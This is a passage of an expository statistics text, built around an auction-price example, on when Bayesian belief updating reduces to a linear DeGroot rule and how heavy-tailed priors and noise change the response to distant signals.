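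For now, a nearly linear response is poor evidence that someone's prior is Gaussian. In *Functional uniqueness and stability of Gaussian priors in optimal L^1 estimation*, Barnes and Dytso (2025) limit how far the prior can be from a Gaussian when the response is nearly linear and the noise is Gaussian, but their bound is weak. It applies to the Lévy distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are that never exceeds 1. If the prior and noise variances are equal, and the posterior mean's average squared deviation from the line is a millionth of that variance, the bound is about 1.1, which rules nothing out. They leave open whether a much tighter bound is possible.

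### Counts and conjugate priors

The linear rule can still be exact when the signal isn't the true value plus independent noise. Suppose the woman wants to know what share of bicycles at this auction house sell for more than their guide price, and her signal is a count from a sample. The likely error is smaller when the true share is near 0 or 1 than when it is near one half, so the noise depends on the true value and the matching condition doesn't apply.

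The usual prior for an unknown share p is a beta distribution, with density proportional to p^(a − 1)(1 − p)^(b − 1) and mean a/(a + b). Suppose a and b are both 2, so her prior mean is 0.5. She then sees 10 bicycles sold, 8 of them above the guide price. The likelihood is proportional to p⁸(1 − p)². Multiplying it by the prior adds the exponents and gives another beta distribution, with a = 10 and b = 4. Her new mean is 10/14, or about 0.71.

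Her prior has the same effect as four earlier sales, two above the guide price and two not. In the form of the DeGroot rule, the signal is the observed share, 0.8, and

new mean = 0.5 + (10/14)(0.8 − 0.5) = 10/14.

The fraction and the new mean are both 10/14 only by coincidence. If 3 of the 10 bicycles had beaten the guide price, the fraction would still have been 10/14, but the new mean would have been 5/14. In general ω is n/(n0 + n), where n is the sample size and n0 is the number of observations the prior is equivalent to. A larger sample moves her further, but for a given sample size the fraction doesn't depend on how many bicycles beat the guide price.

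Statisticians call a family of priors conjugate if updating always leads to another member of the family. Diaconis and Ylvisaker (1979), in *Conjugate Priors for Exponential Families*, point out that this definition is very loose. For example, multiplying every beta density by the same bounded positive function and rescaling gives another conjugate family. They single out the usual conjugate priors by their linear posterior mean, which is the average of the prior mean and the sample mean, weighted by n0 and n. This property holds for a large class of models called exponential families, including a normal prior for a normal mean and a gamma prior for Poisson counts.

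We learn less about the prior from linearity at a single sample size when signals are counts than when they are continuous. After one sale the signal is either 0 or 1, and two points always lie on a straight line, so the rule is linear for every prior. For a sample of n, the rule is linear for any prior whose first n + 1 moments (the averages of p, p², p³ and so on) match those of a beta distribution. Diaconis and Ylvisaker show that only a beta prior makes the rule linear at every sample size.

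The variance formula also works for counts, provided she averages the noise variance over her prior. Her beta prior has a variance of 0.05. The observed share in a sample of 10 has a noise variance of p(1 − p)/10, which averages 0.02 over that prior, so the weight on the observed share is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.02), which is again 10/14. Ericson had already shown in *A Note on the Posterior Mean of a Population Mean* (1969) that the average with weights inversely proportional to variances holds for various distributions besides the normal.

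### The best linear rule as a fallback

If the check fails, the Gaussian formula still gives the linear rule with the smallest expected squared error, because the earlier calculation of how much error a wrong fraction adds did not depend on the shapes of the distributions. A probability lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives this kind of result by pretending that all the variables are normal and copying the answer. This shortcut works because the expected squared error of a linear rule depends only on means, variances and covariances, and normal variables can have the same ones.

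Actuaries have used such linear rules since about 1920, calling them credibility theory, according to Diaconis and Ylvisaker. Statisticians call them Bayes linear methods, which Michael Goldstein did most to develop. The user specifies means, variances and covariances rather than a full distribution. *Bayes linear estimator in the general linear model* (Mukasa, 2025) also derives such estimators by minimising the expected squared error.

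The original bicycle example, with prices of 90, 100 and 110, shows that the fallback can lose little accuracy. The variances were 50 and 120, so the best fixed fraction is 50/170, or about 0.29.

| Friend's figure | Probability of hearing it | Bayes' answer | Best linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 100 | 100 |
| 110 | 0.225 | 103.3 | 102.9 |
| 120 | 0.1 | 105 | 105.9 |
| 130 | 0.025 | 110 | 108.8 |

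Figures below 100 mirror those above it. Bayes' rule has an expected squared error of 35, and the linear rule's is 35.3.

That comparison is an average over all the figures she might hear, and for a particular figure the linear rule can be badly wrong. Suppose her prior is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, and her friend's error is equally likely to be anything up to 55 euros in either direction. The noise variance is about 1,008 and the best fixed fraction is about 0.09. If the friend says 120, the linear rule gives 101.8, but her estimate should hardly move at all. She learns only that the price is between 65 and 175, and she was almost sure of that already. If the friend says 180, the linear rule gives 107.2. But the price must then be at least 125, so 107.2 is impossible, and the posterior mean is about 128.

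Akyol and colleagues computed the posterior mean for this kind of pair, a Gaussian prior with uniform noise. It was far from linear at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1, about the same as here, and practically linear at a ratio of 10. They also proved that the posterior mean approaches a line as the noise becomes small relative to the prior if the prior is Gaussian, and as the noise becomes large if the noise is Gaussian, whatever the shape of the other distribution. The fallback is therefore safest when she trusts a source far more than herself and her own uncertainty is Gaussian, or when she trusts it far less and its errors are Gaussian.

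Cauchy distributions have no variance to minimise, so Chouity and colleagues look for the linear rule whose error has the smallest scale. The woman's prior has a scale of 10 and the noise has a scale of 20, so if she moves a fraction w of the way towards her friend's figure, her error has a scale of 10(1 − w) + 20w. This is smallest when w is zero, so by this standard she should ignore her friend. The posterior mean, by contrast, moves a third of the way and has an error of scale 13.3. It minimises the squared error for each signal, which favours a compromise between two distant peaks. The scale reflects typical errors, and a figure between the peaks is seldom close to the true price.

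## Finding the fraction for small signals when the rule is approximate

The best linear rule uses one fraction for every figure the friend might name, so that fraction is a compromise between figures close to the woman's own estimate and figures far from it. If the friend's figure is close to hers, she can do better with a fraction that fits only nearby figures. The posterior mean plotted against the signal is a curve, and this small-signal fraction is the curve's slope where the signal equals her prior mean. Chen and Zaman derive a formula for it and conclude that every model in their framework becomes the DeGroot rule when signals are small.

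The posterior mean is approximately linear for small signals, as any smooth curve is over a short enough range. To be a DeGroot rule, the line must also meet two conditions. When a friend reports the same figure that a person already holds, her belief must not change, and the slope must lie between 0 and 1, so that her new belief falls between the two figures. The first condition is guaranteed if the prior and the noise are both symmetric, but the second needs stronger assumptions than Chen and Zaman make.

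### From two integrals to a slope

As before, u = θ − θ0 is the price's deviation from her estimate and d is the gap. If the price deviates by u, the friend's error must be d − u. Bayes' rule then gives the change in her belief, h(d), as a ratio of two integrals:

h(d) = N(d)/M(d)

where

N(d) = ∫ u f(θ0 + u) ℓ(d − u) du and M(d) = ∫ f(θ0 + u) ℓ(d − u) du.

M(d) is the probability density of hearing a signal at gap d. N(d) is the same integral with an extra factor of u.

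Suppose the prior is symmetric about θ0 and the noise is symmetric about zero. When d is 0, deviations of +u and −u have equal weight and cancel, so N(0) = 0 and her belief stays at θ0. The quotient rule gives the slope at that point:

h′(0) = N′(0)/M(0) − N(0)M′(0)/M(0)².

The second term is zero because N(0) is zero. In the first term, only the noise density depends on d, and its derivative is the density times the derivative of its logarithm. The derivative of the logarithm is, apart from its sign, the score, which is the rate at which the log of the signal's likelihood changes as the assumed true value changes.

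Let s(e) be the score when the friend's error is e. If the friend has guessed too high, e is positive. Assuming a higher price would then shrink the error, which makes the friend's figure more likely, so s(e) is positive too. The three noise distributions used so far have these scores:

| Noise | Score s(e) |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | e/σε² |
| Laplace | 1/σε if e is positive, −1/σε if e is negative |
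| Cauchy | 2e/(e² + σε²) |

Here σε is the standard deviation of the Gaussian and the scale of the other two. Substituting the score into N′(0) gives Chen and Zaman's result:

ω = the average of u × s(u),

where the average is over the posterior she would hold after a signal equal to θ0.

Symmetry also settles how good the approximation is. Figures equally far above and below her estimate move her equally far in opposite directions, so the expansion of h(d) has no d² term:

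h(d) = ωd + cd³ + smaller terms,

where c is a constant that depends on the two distributions. The error of the straight line is therefore cubic in the gap, and halving the gap divides the error by about eight.

### Gaussian noise and Tweedie's formula

If the noise is Gaussian, the average of u × s(u) is the average of u² divided by σε², so

ω = Var(Θ | x = θ0)/σε².

The numerator is the variance of her posterior after the friend names exactly her own figure. The larger this variance, the further she should move when the friend's figure differs slightly from hers.

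The same relation holds at every signal, and it follows from a well-known identity. Differentiating the Gaussian noise density with respect to d brings down a factor of (u − d)/σε², so M′(d) = [N(d) − dM(d)]/σε². Dividing by M(d) and rearranging gives

h(d) = d + σε² M′(d)/M(d).

This is Tweedie's formula, which Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, credits Robbins with first reporting in 1956. She starts from the friend's figure and corrects it towards the region where such figures are more common. Differentiating again shows that the slope of h at any gap is the posterior variance at that gap divided by σε².

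Tweedie's formula requires Gaussian noise but allows a prior of any shape, although Chen and Zaman describe it as assuming a Gaussian prior. The formula contains only the density of the signals, M, and not the prior. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* describes how geneticists use this. A study that estimates the effects of many genetic variants will overstate the largest ones, because some estimates are large by chance. Geneticists estimate M from the spread of all the estimates and use it to correct each one, without knowing how the true effects are distributed.

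The woman could try the same with a record of her friend's valuations of similar bicycles. Suppose the friend's noise has a standard deviation of 20 and the record contains 1,000 valuations, with 178 within 5 euros of 100, 161 within 5 euros of 90 and another 161 within 5 euros of 110. The second derivative of log M at 100 is then roughly (2 × log 161 − 2 × log 178)/10², or −0.0020. Differentiating Tweedie's formula shows that the slope is 1 plus the product of σε² and this derivative, which gives 1 − 400 × 0.0020 = 0.20.

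This agrees with the fraction for a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 10, but in practice such agreement would be lucky. With counts of this size, chance variation would typically cause an error of about 0.7 in the slope. To reduce this error to 0.05, she would need a couple of hundred thousand valuations or a smooth curve fitted to the whole histogram.

### A Gaussian prior

The gap is the sum of the price's deviation and the friend's error, and Bayes' rule treats the two alike. She attributes to the error whatever part of the gap she doesn't attribute to the price. If she swapped the distributions of the deviation and the error, her fraction would change from ω to 1 − ω.

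This gives a second shortcut. If the prior is Gaussian, the previous argument applies to the friend's error instead of the price, with σ0² in place of σε². Once she knows the signal, she is exactly as uncertain about the error as about the price, since the two add up to a known number. The error's share of a small gap is therefore Var(Θ | x = θ0)/σ0², and the price's share is

ω = 1 − Var(Θ | x = θ0)/σ0².

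So the small-signal fraction is the proportion of her prior variance that a signal at θ0 would remove. When both distributions are Gaussian, every signal removes the same proportion.

Suppose her prior is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 euros and her friend's errors have a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10 euros. After a signal of 100, her posterior density is proportional to exp(−u²/2 − |u|), where u is the deviation from 100 in units of 10 euros. For positive u, completing the square gives a constant times exp(−(u + 1)²/2). This has the shape of a standard Gaussian curve above 1, shifted left to start at zero. The density for negative u is its mirror image.

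The variance of such a curve is 2 − λ, where λ is the height of the standard Gaussian curve at 1 divided by the area under it beyond 1. Here λ = 0.2420/0.1587 = 1.525, so the variance is 0.475 and the small-signal fraction is 0.525. The best linear rule uses the noise variance, which is 2 for Laplace noise of scale 1, and gives a fraction of 1/3.

| Friend's figure | Bayes' answer | With a fraction of 0.525 | Best linear rule |
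|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 101.05 | 101.05 | 100.67 |
| 105 | 102.59 | 102.63 | 101.67 |
| 110 | 104.97 | 105.25 | 103.33 |

When the figure rises from 105 to 110, the gap doubles and the error of the small-signal rule grows from 0.036 to 0.28 euros, close to the predicted factor of eight. For all three figures, the best linear rule is much further from the Bayesian answer than the small-signal rule is.

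The two fractions differ so much because a Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails. Most of the friend's errors are small, and a few are very large. A figure near 100 probably contains a small error, so it deserves more trust than the friend's overall variance implies. The best linear rule applies the same fraction to every figure, and the rare large errors lower that fraction.

### Fractions for other pairs

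Chen and Zaman work out the slope for the remaining combinations of the three distributions. Their formulas for Gaussian and Laplace priors with Cauchy noise involve special functions, but the formula for two Laplace distributions is σ0/(σ0 + σε), where σ0 and σε are their scales. The same formula applies to two Cauchy distributions, but for Laplace distributions with unequal scales it holds only near the prior mean.

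The table gives the small-signal fractions for all nine pairs in two cases, with the noise scale equal to the prior's and with it twice as large. For a Gaussian, the scale is the standard deviation.

| Prior | Noise | Fraction, equal scales | Best linear rule, equal scales | Fraction, noise scale doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Gaussian | Laplace | 0.525 | 0.333 | 0.321 |
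| Gaussian | Cauchy | 0.475 | – | 0.254 |
| Laplace | Gaussian | 0.475 | 0.667 | 0.254 |
| Laplace | Laplace | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| Laplace | Cauchy | 0.447 | – | 0.276 |
| Cauchy | Gaussian | 0.525 | – | 0.321 |
| Cauchy | Laplace | 0.553 | – | 0.391 |
| Cauchy | Cauchy | 0.5 | 0.5 by symmetry | 0.333 |

When the scales are equal, the shape of the distributions hardly matters, and someone who moves halfway will be roughly right for any of these pairs. When the noise scale doubles, the fractions range from 0.2 to 0.39. The Gaussian formula gives the lowest, 0.2, so someone who uses it by default will tend to move too little towards figures close to their own.

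The shape of the noise distribution matters more as the friend's signals get noisier. With a Gaussian prior and very noisy signals, the fraction is about (σ0/σε)² for Gaussian noise and about twice that for Cauchy noise. For Laplace noise it is about 0.8 × σ0/σε, which shrinks much more slowly as the noise grows. If the noise scale is ten times the prior's, the fraction is about 0.01 for Gaussian noise, 0.02 for Cauchy and 0.08 for Laplace.

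Chen and Zaman also treat a friend whose figure may have nothing to do with the quantity. Suppose the woman's prior and her friend's noise are Gaussian with standard deviations of 10 and 20, so that ω would normally be 0.2, but there is a one-in-five chance that the friend has mixed up the lot numbers and valued another bicycle. If figures for the other bicycles are Gaussian with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 50, a figure of 100 has a 0.9 probability of being about the right bicycle, and the small-signal fraction is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If the other bicycles average 300 instead, a figure near 100 is almost certainly about hers, and the fraction goes back to 0.2.

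### When the slope is not between 0 and 1

The slope need not be less than one when the prior and the noise are both symmetric and proper (meaning that their probabilities add up to one), although Chen and Zaman state that it must be. Suppose the woman has seen two nearly identical bicycles in the catalogue, one that always sells for 80 and one that always sells for 120, and she has no idea which is hers. Her prior is symmetric, with a mean of 100. Her friend's errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10.

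Suppose the friend says 101. That is 19 away from 120 and 21 away from 80, which makes 120 about 1.5 times as likely as 80. Her posterior mean is therefore 103.95, almost four times as far from 100 as the figure she heard. In general, a figure of 100 + d gives a posterior mean of 100 + 20 × tanh(d/5). Since tanh has a slope of one at zero, the small-signal fraction is 20/5 = 4. The shortcut for Gaussian noise gives the same answer, because a figure of 100 would leave her with a variance of 400, which is 4 times the noise variance of 100.

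The two exact prices simplify the arithmetic but aren't essential. If each price is instead the centre of a Gaussian hump with a standard deviation of 5, the slope is still 2.76.

Swapping the two distributions gives a slope of 1 − 4 = −3. Her prior is now Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, and her friend's figure is always exactly 20 euros too high or too low, with equal probability. If the friend says 101, the price is either 81 or 121. She thinks 81 is more likely because it is nearer to 100, so her estimate falls to 97.05, away from the friend's figure, even though she assumes no bias in the friend's errors.

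Both cases go wrong because one of the distributions has two peaks. Chambers and Healy (2012) prove in *Updating Toward the Signal* that the posterior mean always lies between the prior mean and the signal if the prior and the noise are independent, symmetric and single-peaked. The small-signal fraction is then between 0 and 1, inclusive. It is exactly 1, for example, when she considers every price between 50 and 150 equally likely and her friend's errors are spread evenly between −10 and +10. If her friend's figure is near the middle of her range, the price must be within 10 euros of it, and her prior favors neither side, so she should take the figure as her estimate.

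Chambers and Healy also prove a converse, that if the posterior mean lies between the prior mean and the signal for every uniform noise distribution, then the prior must be symmetric and single-peaked. For a particular kind of noise, the posterior mean can still lie in that range when the prior has two peaks, as in the coin-toss example in the previous section.

The two shortcuts also bound the slope. With a Gaussian prior, the slope is one minus a positive number, so it is below one but can be negative. With Gaussian noise, the slope is the posterior variance divided by the noise variance σε², so it is never negative. It is also at most one if the prior is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. Gaussian, Laplace and uniform distributions are log-concave. Multiplying a log-concave prior, symmetric or not, by a Gaussian likelihood gives a posterior at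 least as concentrated as the likelihood alone, so the posterior variance is at most σε².

*Imprecision Attenuates Updating* (Vaeth, 2025) shows that a noisier source always deserves a smaller fraction when the prior is symmetric and log-concave and the noise is symmetric and single-peaked. Here, one kind of noise is noisier, or less precise, than another if the ratio of its density to the other's never falls as the error gets larger. Increasing the scale of Gaussian or Laplace noise makes it less precise in this sense, so the posterior mean moves closer to the prior mean for every signal. Making the prior more precise has the same effect if the noise is log-concave.

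Variance alone is not enough to rank two sources whose noise distributions have different shapes. Laplace noise of scale 1 has twice the variance of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, but with a Gaussian prior of variance 1, the small-signal fraction is 0.525 for the Laplace noise and 0.5 for the Gaussian. Neither is less precise than the other by Vaeth's definition, because the ratio of the Laplace density to the Gaussian density first falls and then rises as the size of the error grows.

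### Skewed priors

Without symmetry, the straight line may not pass through the old belief. Suppose the woman thinks the bicycle will probably fetch 90 euros, with a one-in-four chance that it is a collector's model worth 130. Her prior mean is again 100. The noise in her friend's estimate is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, and the friend says 100.

She should lower her estimate to about 90.2 euros, even though the friend's figure of 100 matches it. The friend's error is 10 if the price is 90 and 30 if the price is 130. An error of 30 is far less likely, so the probability of a collector's model falls from 25 per cent to 0.6 per cent. In units of 10 euros measured from her prior mean, a signal of 0 has moved her belief from 0 to −0.98.

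Near 100, her posterior mean is approximately 90.2 + 0.1d. No choice of ω turns this into θ0 + ωd, because the starting point is almost 10 euros too low. Moving the starting point doesn't make the rule work either, because her belief stays at 100 only if the friend says 110, halfway between the two possible prices, and the slope there is 3.

Chambers and Healy illustrate the same problem with a smooth, lopsided prior and uniform noise. A signal at the prior mean limits the possible values to a window around it, and if the prior is higher on one side of the window, the posterior mean shifts toward that side. They prove that a symmetric prior and symmetric noise always prevent this shift, and show that only a symmetric prior prevents it for every uniform noise distribution. A particular pair can avoid the shift without symmetry, since a prior and noise that are lopsided in the same way still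 give a fraction of exactly one half.

When the noise is Gaussian and the gap is zero, Tweedie's formula gives the shift in her estimate as σε² times the slope of log M at the prior mean. A long upper tail pulls the prior mean above the most common prices, so M, the density of the friend's figures, is usually already falling there, and hearing her own figure from her friend lowers her estimate. Before she uses a small-signal fraction, she should therefore work out what she would believe if her friend named exactly her own figure. If it differs from her own figure, she needs that new starting point as well as a slope.

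### A small gap and a weak signal

Chen and Zaman say their result applies to "weak informational signals (i.e., small signals)", but how much information a signal carries is different from how far it lies from the prior mean. Suppose the woman's prior is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 euros. If an expert with a noise standard deviation of 1 euro says 101, the gap from her prior mean is small, but the signal is highly informative, so she moves 99 per cent of the way to 101 and her standard deviation falls from 10 to about 1. If a friend with a noise standard deviation of 100 says 150, the gap is large, but the signal carries very little information, so she moves by about half a euro.

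Their proof concerns the small gap. Weak signals need a separate argument, and for Gaussian noise it leads to an even simpler rule. The likelihood of a signal at gap d is proportional to exp(ud/σε² − u²/(2σε²)). If σε is large compared with her uncertainty and the gap is not extreme, the exponent is small, and the exponential is close to one plus its exponent. Averaging over the prior then gives

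h(d) ≈ (σ0²/σε²)d − κ/(2σε²)

where κ (kappa) is the prior average of u³, which is zero for a symmetric prior. The fraction is therefore about σ0²/σε² whatever the prior's shape, in line with the result of Akyol and colleagues that the posterior mean approaches a straight line as Gaussian noise grows.

With more noise, the approximation works even for the awkward priors. Suppose the bicycle sells for either 80 or 120, and the friend's noise has a standard deviation of 100 instead of 10. The prior variance is 400 and the noise variance is 10,000, so the fraction is about 0.04. If the friend says 150, the approximate estimate is 102 and the exact one is 101.99. With the possible collector's model, the prior variance is 300 and κ is 6,000, so the fraction is 0.03 and the constant is −0.3 euros. If the friend says 150, the approximate estimate is about 101.2, which matches the exact answer to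 one decimal place. If the friend says 100, which agrees with her prior mean, this now lowers her estimate by only 0.3 euros instead of nearly 10.

For other kinds of noise, weakness alone does not make the rule linear. If the noise density is nearly straight across the whole width of the prior, then ℓ(d − u) is approximately ℓ(d) × [1 + u × s(d)], and the same averaging gives

h(d) ≈ σ0² × s(d).

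Chen and Zaman obtain this for a narrow uniform prior that extends δ on each side of θ0. Their formula has δ²/3, the variance of that prior, in place of σ0², so the result doesn't depend on the prior being uniform. The shift is approximately proportional to the score, and of the three kinds of noise, only the Gaussian has a score proportional to the gap.

Suppose the woman's prior is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, and the noise has a scale of 100. Her estimate of 100 rises by the following amounts, in euros:

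| Friend's figure | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise | Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

All these signals are weak, since none moves her estimate by more than 3 euros. Under Gaussian noise, the shift stays proportional to the gap. Under Cauchy noise, it is nearly proportional only while the gap is small compared with the noise scale of 100. The proportional range is smallest under Laplace noise, whose density has a corner at zero error. The shift then stops growing once the gap is more than about twice the prior's standard deviation, however noisy the friend's signal is.

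## Telling when a signal is too large for the rule

How quickly the small-signal fraction loses accuracy as the gap grows depends on the tails of the prior and the noise. In the earlier example with a Gaussian prior and Laplace noise, both with a scale of 10 euros, the fraction was 0.525. With 10 euros as the unit, the woman's belief moves by these amounts:

| Gap | Bayes' rule | Small-signal rule | Best linear rule |
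|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.259 | 0.263 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.497 | 0.525 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.839 | 1.050 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 2.101 | 1.333 |

The small-signal rule overstates the move by less than 10 per cent for gaps up to about 1.3, or 13 euros. It overstates the move by a quarter at a gap of 2, and at 4 it gives more than twice the right answer. The best linear rule is more accurate from a gap of about 1.9, but beyond 2.9 it overshoots too. Under both rules the move keeps growing with the gap, while the Bayesian answer levels off just below 1, so her friend can never raise her estimate by more than 10 euros.

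### Why her belief stops moving

With a Gaussian prior, the change in her belief is exactly

h(d) = σ0² × the average of s(e)

where s(e) is again the score of the friend's error and the average is over her posterior. This follows from the ratio N(d)/M(d). The slope of the Gaussian prior density at a deviation u is −u/σ0² times the density, so integrating N(d) by parts replaces the factor u with σ0² times the score.

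For Laplace noise, the score is always 1/σε or −1/σε, so the change is

h(d) = (σ0²/σε) × [P(too high) − P(too low)].

At a gap of 2, she is 92 per cent sure that the figure is too high, and 0.92 − 0.08 gives the 0.84 in the table. At a gap of 4, she is almost certain. The difference between the two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the move cannot exceed σ0²/σε. Chen and Zaman derive the same cap by working out the integrals.

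For Cauchy noise, the score falls roughly like 2/e once the error e is large. If the friend's figure is very far from hers, nearly all of the gap d must be error, so her estimate moves by about 2σ0²/d, which shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. With a noise scale of 10 euros, her estimate rises most, by about 7.5 euros, when the friend says 125. A figure of 200 raises it by only 2 euros. With Gaussian noise, the score keeps growing with the error, so her belief keeps moving as the friend's figure gets further away.

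If the prior has heavy tails and the noise is Gaussian, the same formulas apply to the friend's error instead of the price. With a Laplace prior and a distant figure, her estimate falls σε²/σ0 short of the figure. With a Cauchy prior it falls about 2σε²/d short, so the more extreme the figure, the closer her estimate is to it.

The next table gives her new estimate for five pairs of distributions, all with a scale of 10 euros.

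| Prior | Noise | Friend says 110 | 120 | 140 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian | 105.0 | 110.0 | 120.0 | 150.0 |
| Gaussian | Laplace | 105.0 | 108.4 | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| Gaussian | Cauchy | 104.5 | 107.2 | 105.6 | 102.0 |
| Laplace | Gaussian | 105.0 | 111.6 | 130.0 | 190.0 |
| Cauchy | Gaussian | 105.5 | 112.8 | 134.4 | 198.0 |

The choice of distributions changes her answer by about a euro when the friend says 110, but by 96 euros when the friend says 200.

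### Comparing the tails

A large gap means that the price is unusual, the friend's error is unusual, or both are somewhat unusual. Suppose the gap is 40 euros and the prior and the noise both have a scale of 10. To compare the explanations, she can multiply the height of the prior density by the height of the noise density for each one, with each height measured relative to its own density's peak.

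With two Gaussians, a price deviation of 20 and an error of 20 give e⁻² × e⁻², or 0.018, while a single error of 40 gives e⁻⁸, or 0.0003. Two moderate surprises are much more probable than one extreme surprise, so she compromises. With two Laplace distributions, every way of dividing the 40 euros gives e⁻⁴, and the average over all of them is halfway. With two Cauchy distributions, the equal division gives 0.04 and a single error of 40 gives 0.059. One big surprise is then more probable than two moderate ones, which is why her posterior had two peaks in the earlier Cauchy example.

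When the tails differ, she attributes most of the gap to the source with the heavier tail. With a Gaussian prior and Cauchy noise, the density at an error of 40 is 0.059 of its peak, while the density at a price deviation of 40 is 0.0003 of its peak, so she concludes that her friend is wrong. With a Cauchy prior and Gaussian noise, she concludes that her own estimate was wrong.

Chen and Zaman sort the nine pairs by how the belief responds to a distant signal. In a "bounded shift" the response levels off at a cap, in "bounded confidence" it shrinks toward zero, and in "overreaction" the belief moves almost all the way to the signal.

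| Prior | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise | Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | DeGroot | Bounded shift | Bounded confidence |
| Laplace | Overreaction | Bounded shift if σ0 < σε; DeGroot if equal; overreaction if σ0 > σε | Bounded confidence |
| Cauchy | Overreaction | Overreaction | DeGroot |

"Overreaction" is a misleading name here, because the belief never moves past the signal and Bayes' rule fully justifies the change. Chen and Zaman give the example of a trader who is very unsure what a stock is worth and then reads a precise earnings report.

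With two Laplace distributions, the outcome depends on which scale is larger. If the noise has the larger scale, the cap on how far her estimate moves is 2σ0²σε/(σε² − σ0²). A prior scale of 10 euros and a noise scale of 20 give a cap of 13.3 euros. With a noise scale of 11 the cap is about 105 euros, so she would rarely notice it, and with equal scales there is no cap. If the prior has the larger scale, her estimate instead ends up a fixed distance short of a distant figure. That distance is 13.3 euros for a prior scale of 20 and a noise scale of 10.

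Two of their large-signal formulas are missing a factor of two. For a Laplace prior with Cauchy noise, they give the shift as 2σ0²/d, the same as for a Gaussian prior. The general result is twice the prior variance divided by the gap d, and a Laplace distribution of scale σ0 has a variance of 2σ0², so the shift should be 4σ0²/d. With a prior scale of 10 euros, a figure 200 euros from her estimate moves it by about 2 euros, not 1. The other formula is the one for a Cauchy prior with Laplace noise.

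For everyday use, Chen and Zaman replace the capped curve with two straight pieces. The woman moves by the small-signal fraction of the gap until that amount reaches the cap, and by the cap for any larger gap. In the opening example, she would move by 0.525 of the gap for gaps up to 19 euros, and by 10 euros for larger ones. This shortcut is least accurate at a gap of 19 euros, where the two pieces meet and it is off by about 1.8 euros.

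### A source that may know nothing

People also discount distant opinions for the simpler reason that the speaker may know nothing about the subject. Martins (2008), in *Bayesian Updating Rules in Continuous Opinion Dynamics Models*, included this possibility in the noise model. With probability p, the source is informed and reports the true value plus Gaussian noise. Otherwise, it reports a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, regardless of the true value.

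Suppose the woman again wants to know what share of bicycles at the auction house sell above their guide price. Her prior is Gaussian with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. She gives her friend a 0.7 probability of being informed, in which case the friend's noise also has a standard deviation of 0.1. An informed friend would move her halfway and an uninformed one not at all, so her fraction is half the probability that the friend is informed, given the figure she has just heard:

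q = pN/(pN + 1 − p)

Here N is the density of the figure if the friend is informed. It is Gaussian with mean θ0 and variance σ0² + σε², because her own uncertainty and the friend's noise both add to the variance.

If the friend says 0.55, N is 2.65, q is 0.86 and the effective fraction is 0.43. If the friend says 0.9, N is 0.05, q is 0.11 and the fraction is 0.05. Either answer moves her from 0.5 to about 0.52. She moves furthest, to about 0.57, when the friend says about 0.73, because that is well away from 0.5 but still credible.

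The exponent in Martins's preprint leaves out the noise variance. With that exponent, the fraction at a gap of 0.05 is 0.45, which is nearly correct, but at a gap of 0.4 it is 0.0016, which is more than thirty times too small.

Martins wanted to explain bounded confidence models, an older family that Guillaume Deffuant, Rainer Hegselmann and others developed around 2000. In these models, people apply the DeGroot rule to anyone whose opinion lies within a threshold distance and ignore everyone else. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and a person moves halfway toward any friend within it. She moves by 0.12 if the friend is 0.24 away, but not at all if the friend is 0.26 away. Bayes' rule never gives such a jump if the prior has a smooth density, so the threshold is at best an approximation. Martins obtains it by replacing q with a step from 1 to 0. In the Bayesian version, a distant opinion keeps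 some influence, though it may be negligible.

In Martins's simulations, the two kinds of model behaved alike. With a fixed standard deviation of 0.02, 10,000 simulated people ended up in seven lasting camps, but with 0.1 they reached a consensus. The standard deviation therefore plays the same role as the threshold. Changing p from 0.7 to 0.99 made little difference.

Chen and Zaman generalise this to sources that sometimes describe something else, and the result depends on what that something else might be. In the earlier example, with a one-in-five chance of a mixed-up lot number and other bicycles averaging 100 euros, a figure of 120 euros moves the woman's estimate by 3.5 euros and 150 moves it by 5.5 euros, but 200 moves it by only 6 cents.

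Suppose instead that the friend could only have confused her bicycle with the next lot, for which his figures would be Gaussian with mean 200 and standard deviation 10. A figure of 200 again hardly moves her. But 300 is too high even for the next lot, so she attributes it to her own bicycle and moves a fifth of the way, to 140. Allowing for one specific mistake therefore doesn't protect her against others.

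### Outliers and conflicting sources

Long before anyone modelled opinions, statisticians faced this problem when deciding what to do with a reading that disagreed with all the others. Bruno de Finetti argued in 1961 that a Bayesian needs no separate rule for discarding such readings, because Bayes' rule already reduces their influence if the model of errors is realistic. In 1973 Philip Dawid established conditions on the tails of the distributions under which a single observation loses all its influence as it moves further away. The same reasoning, applied in reverse, shows when the prior loses its influence instead. In 1979 Anthony O'Hagan gave conditions that are easier to verify.

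O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review fifty years of this work. They object to Gaussian models because a compromise between two distant sources may agree with neither. For example, the woman with a Gaussian prior at 100 whose friend said 500 moves to 180. This new estimate is 8 of her own standard deviations from 100 and 16 of the friend's from 500, yet she is surer of it than of her first guess. Heavier tails resolve the conflict by wholly or partly rejecting one source. Cauchy noise leads to complete rejection in the limit, while Laplace noise leaves the source with a fixed amount of influence. O'Hagan and Pericchi also warn that the proofs don't yet cover models as complex as those statisticians routinely use.

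In 1990 O'Hagan proposed a way to predict which of two conflicting groups of sources the posterior will follow when the tails of their distributions fall as a power of the distance. The credence of a distribution is that power, so a Cauchy distribution has a credence of 2. The credences of independent sources that agree are added together, and if the two groups are far enough apart, the posterior follows the one with the higher total.

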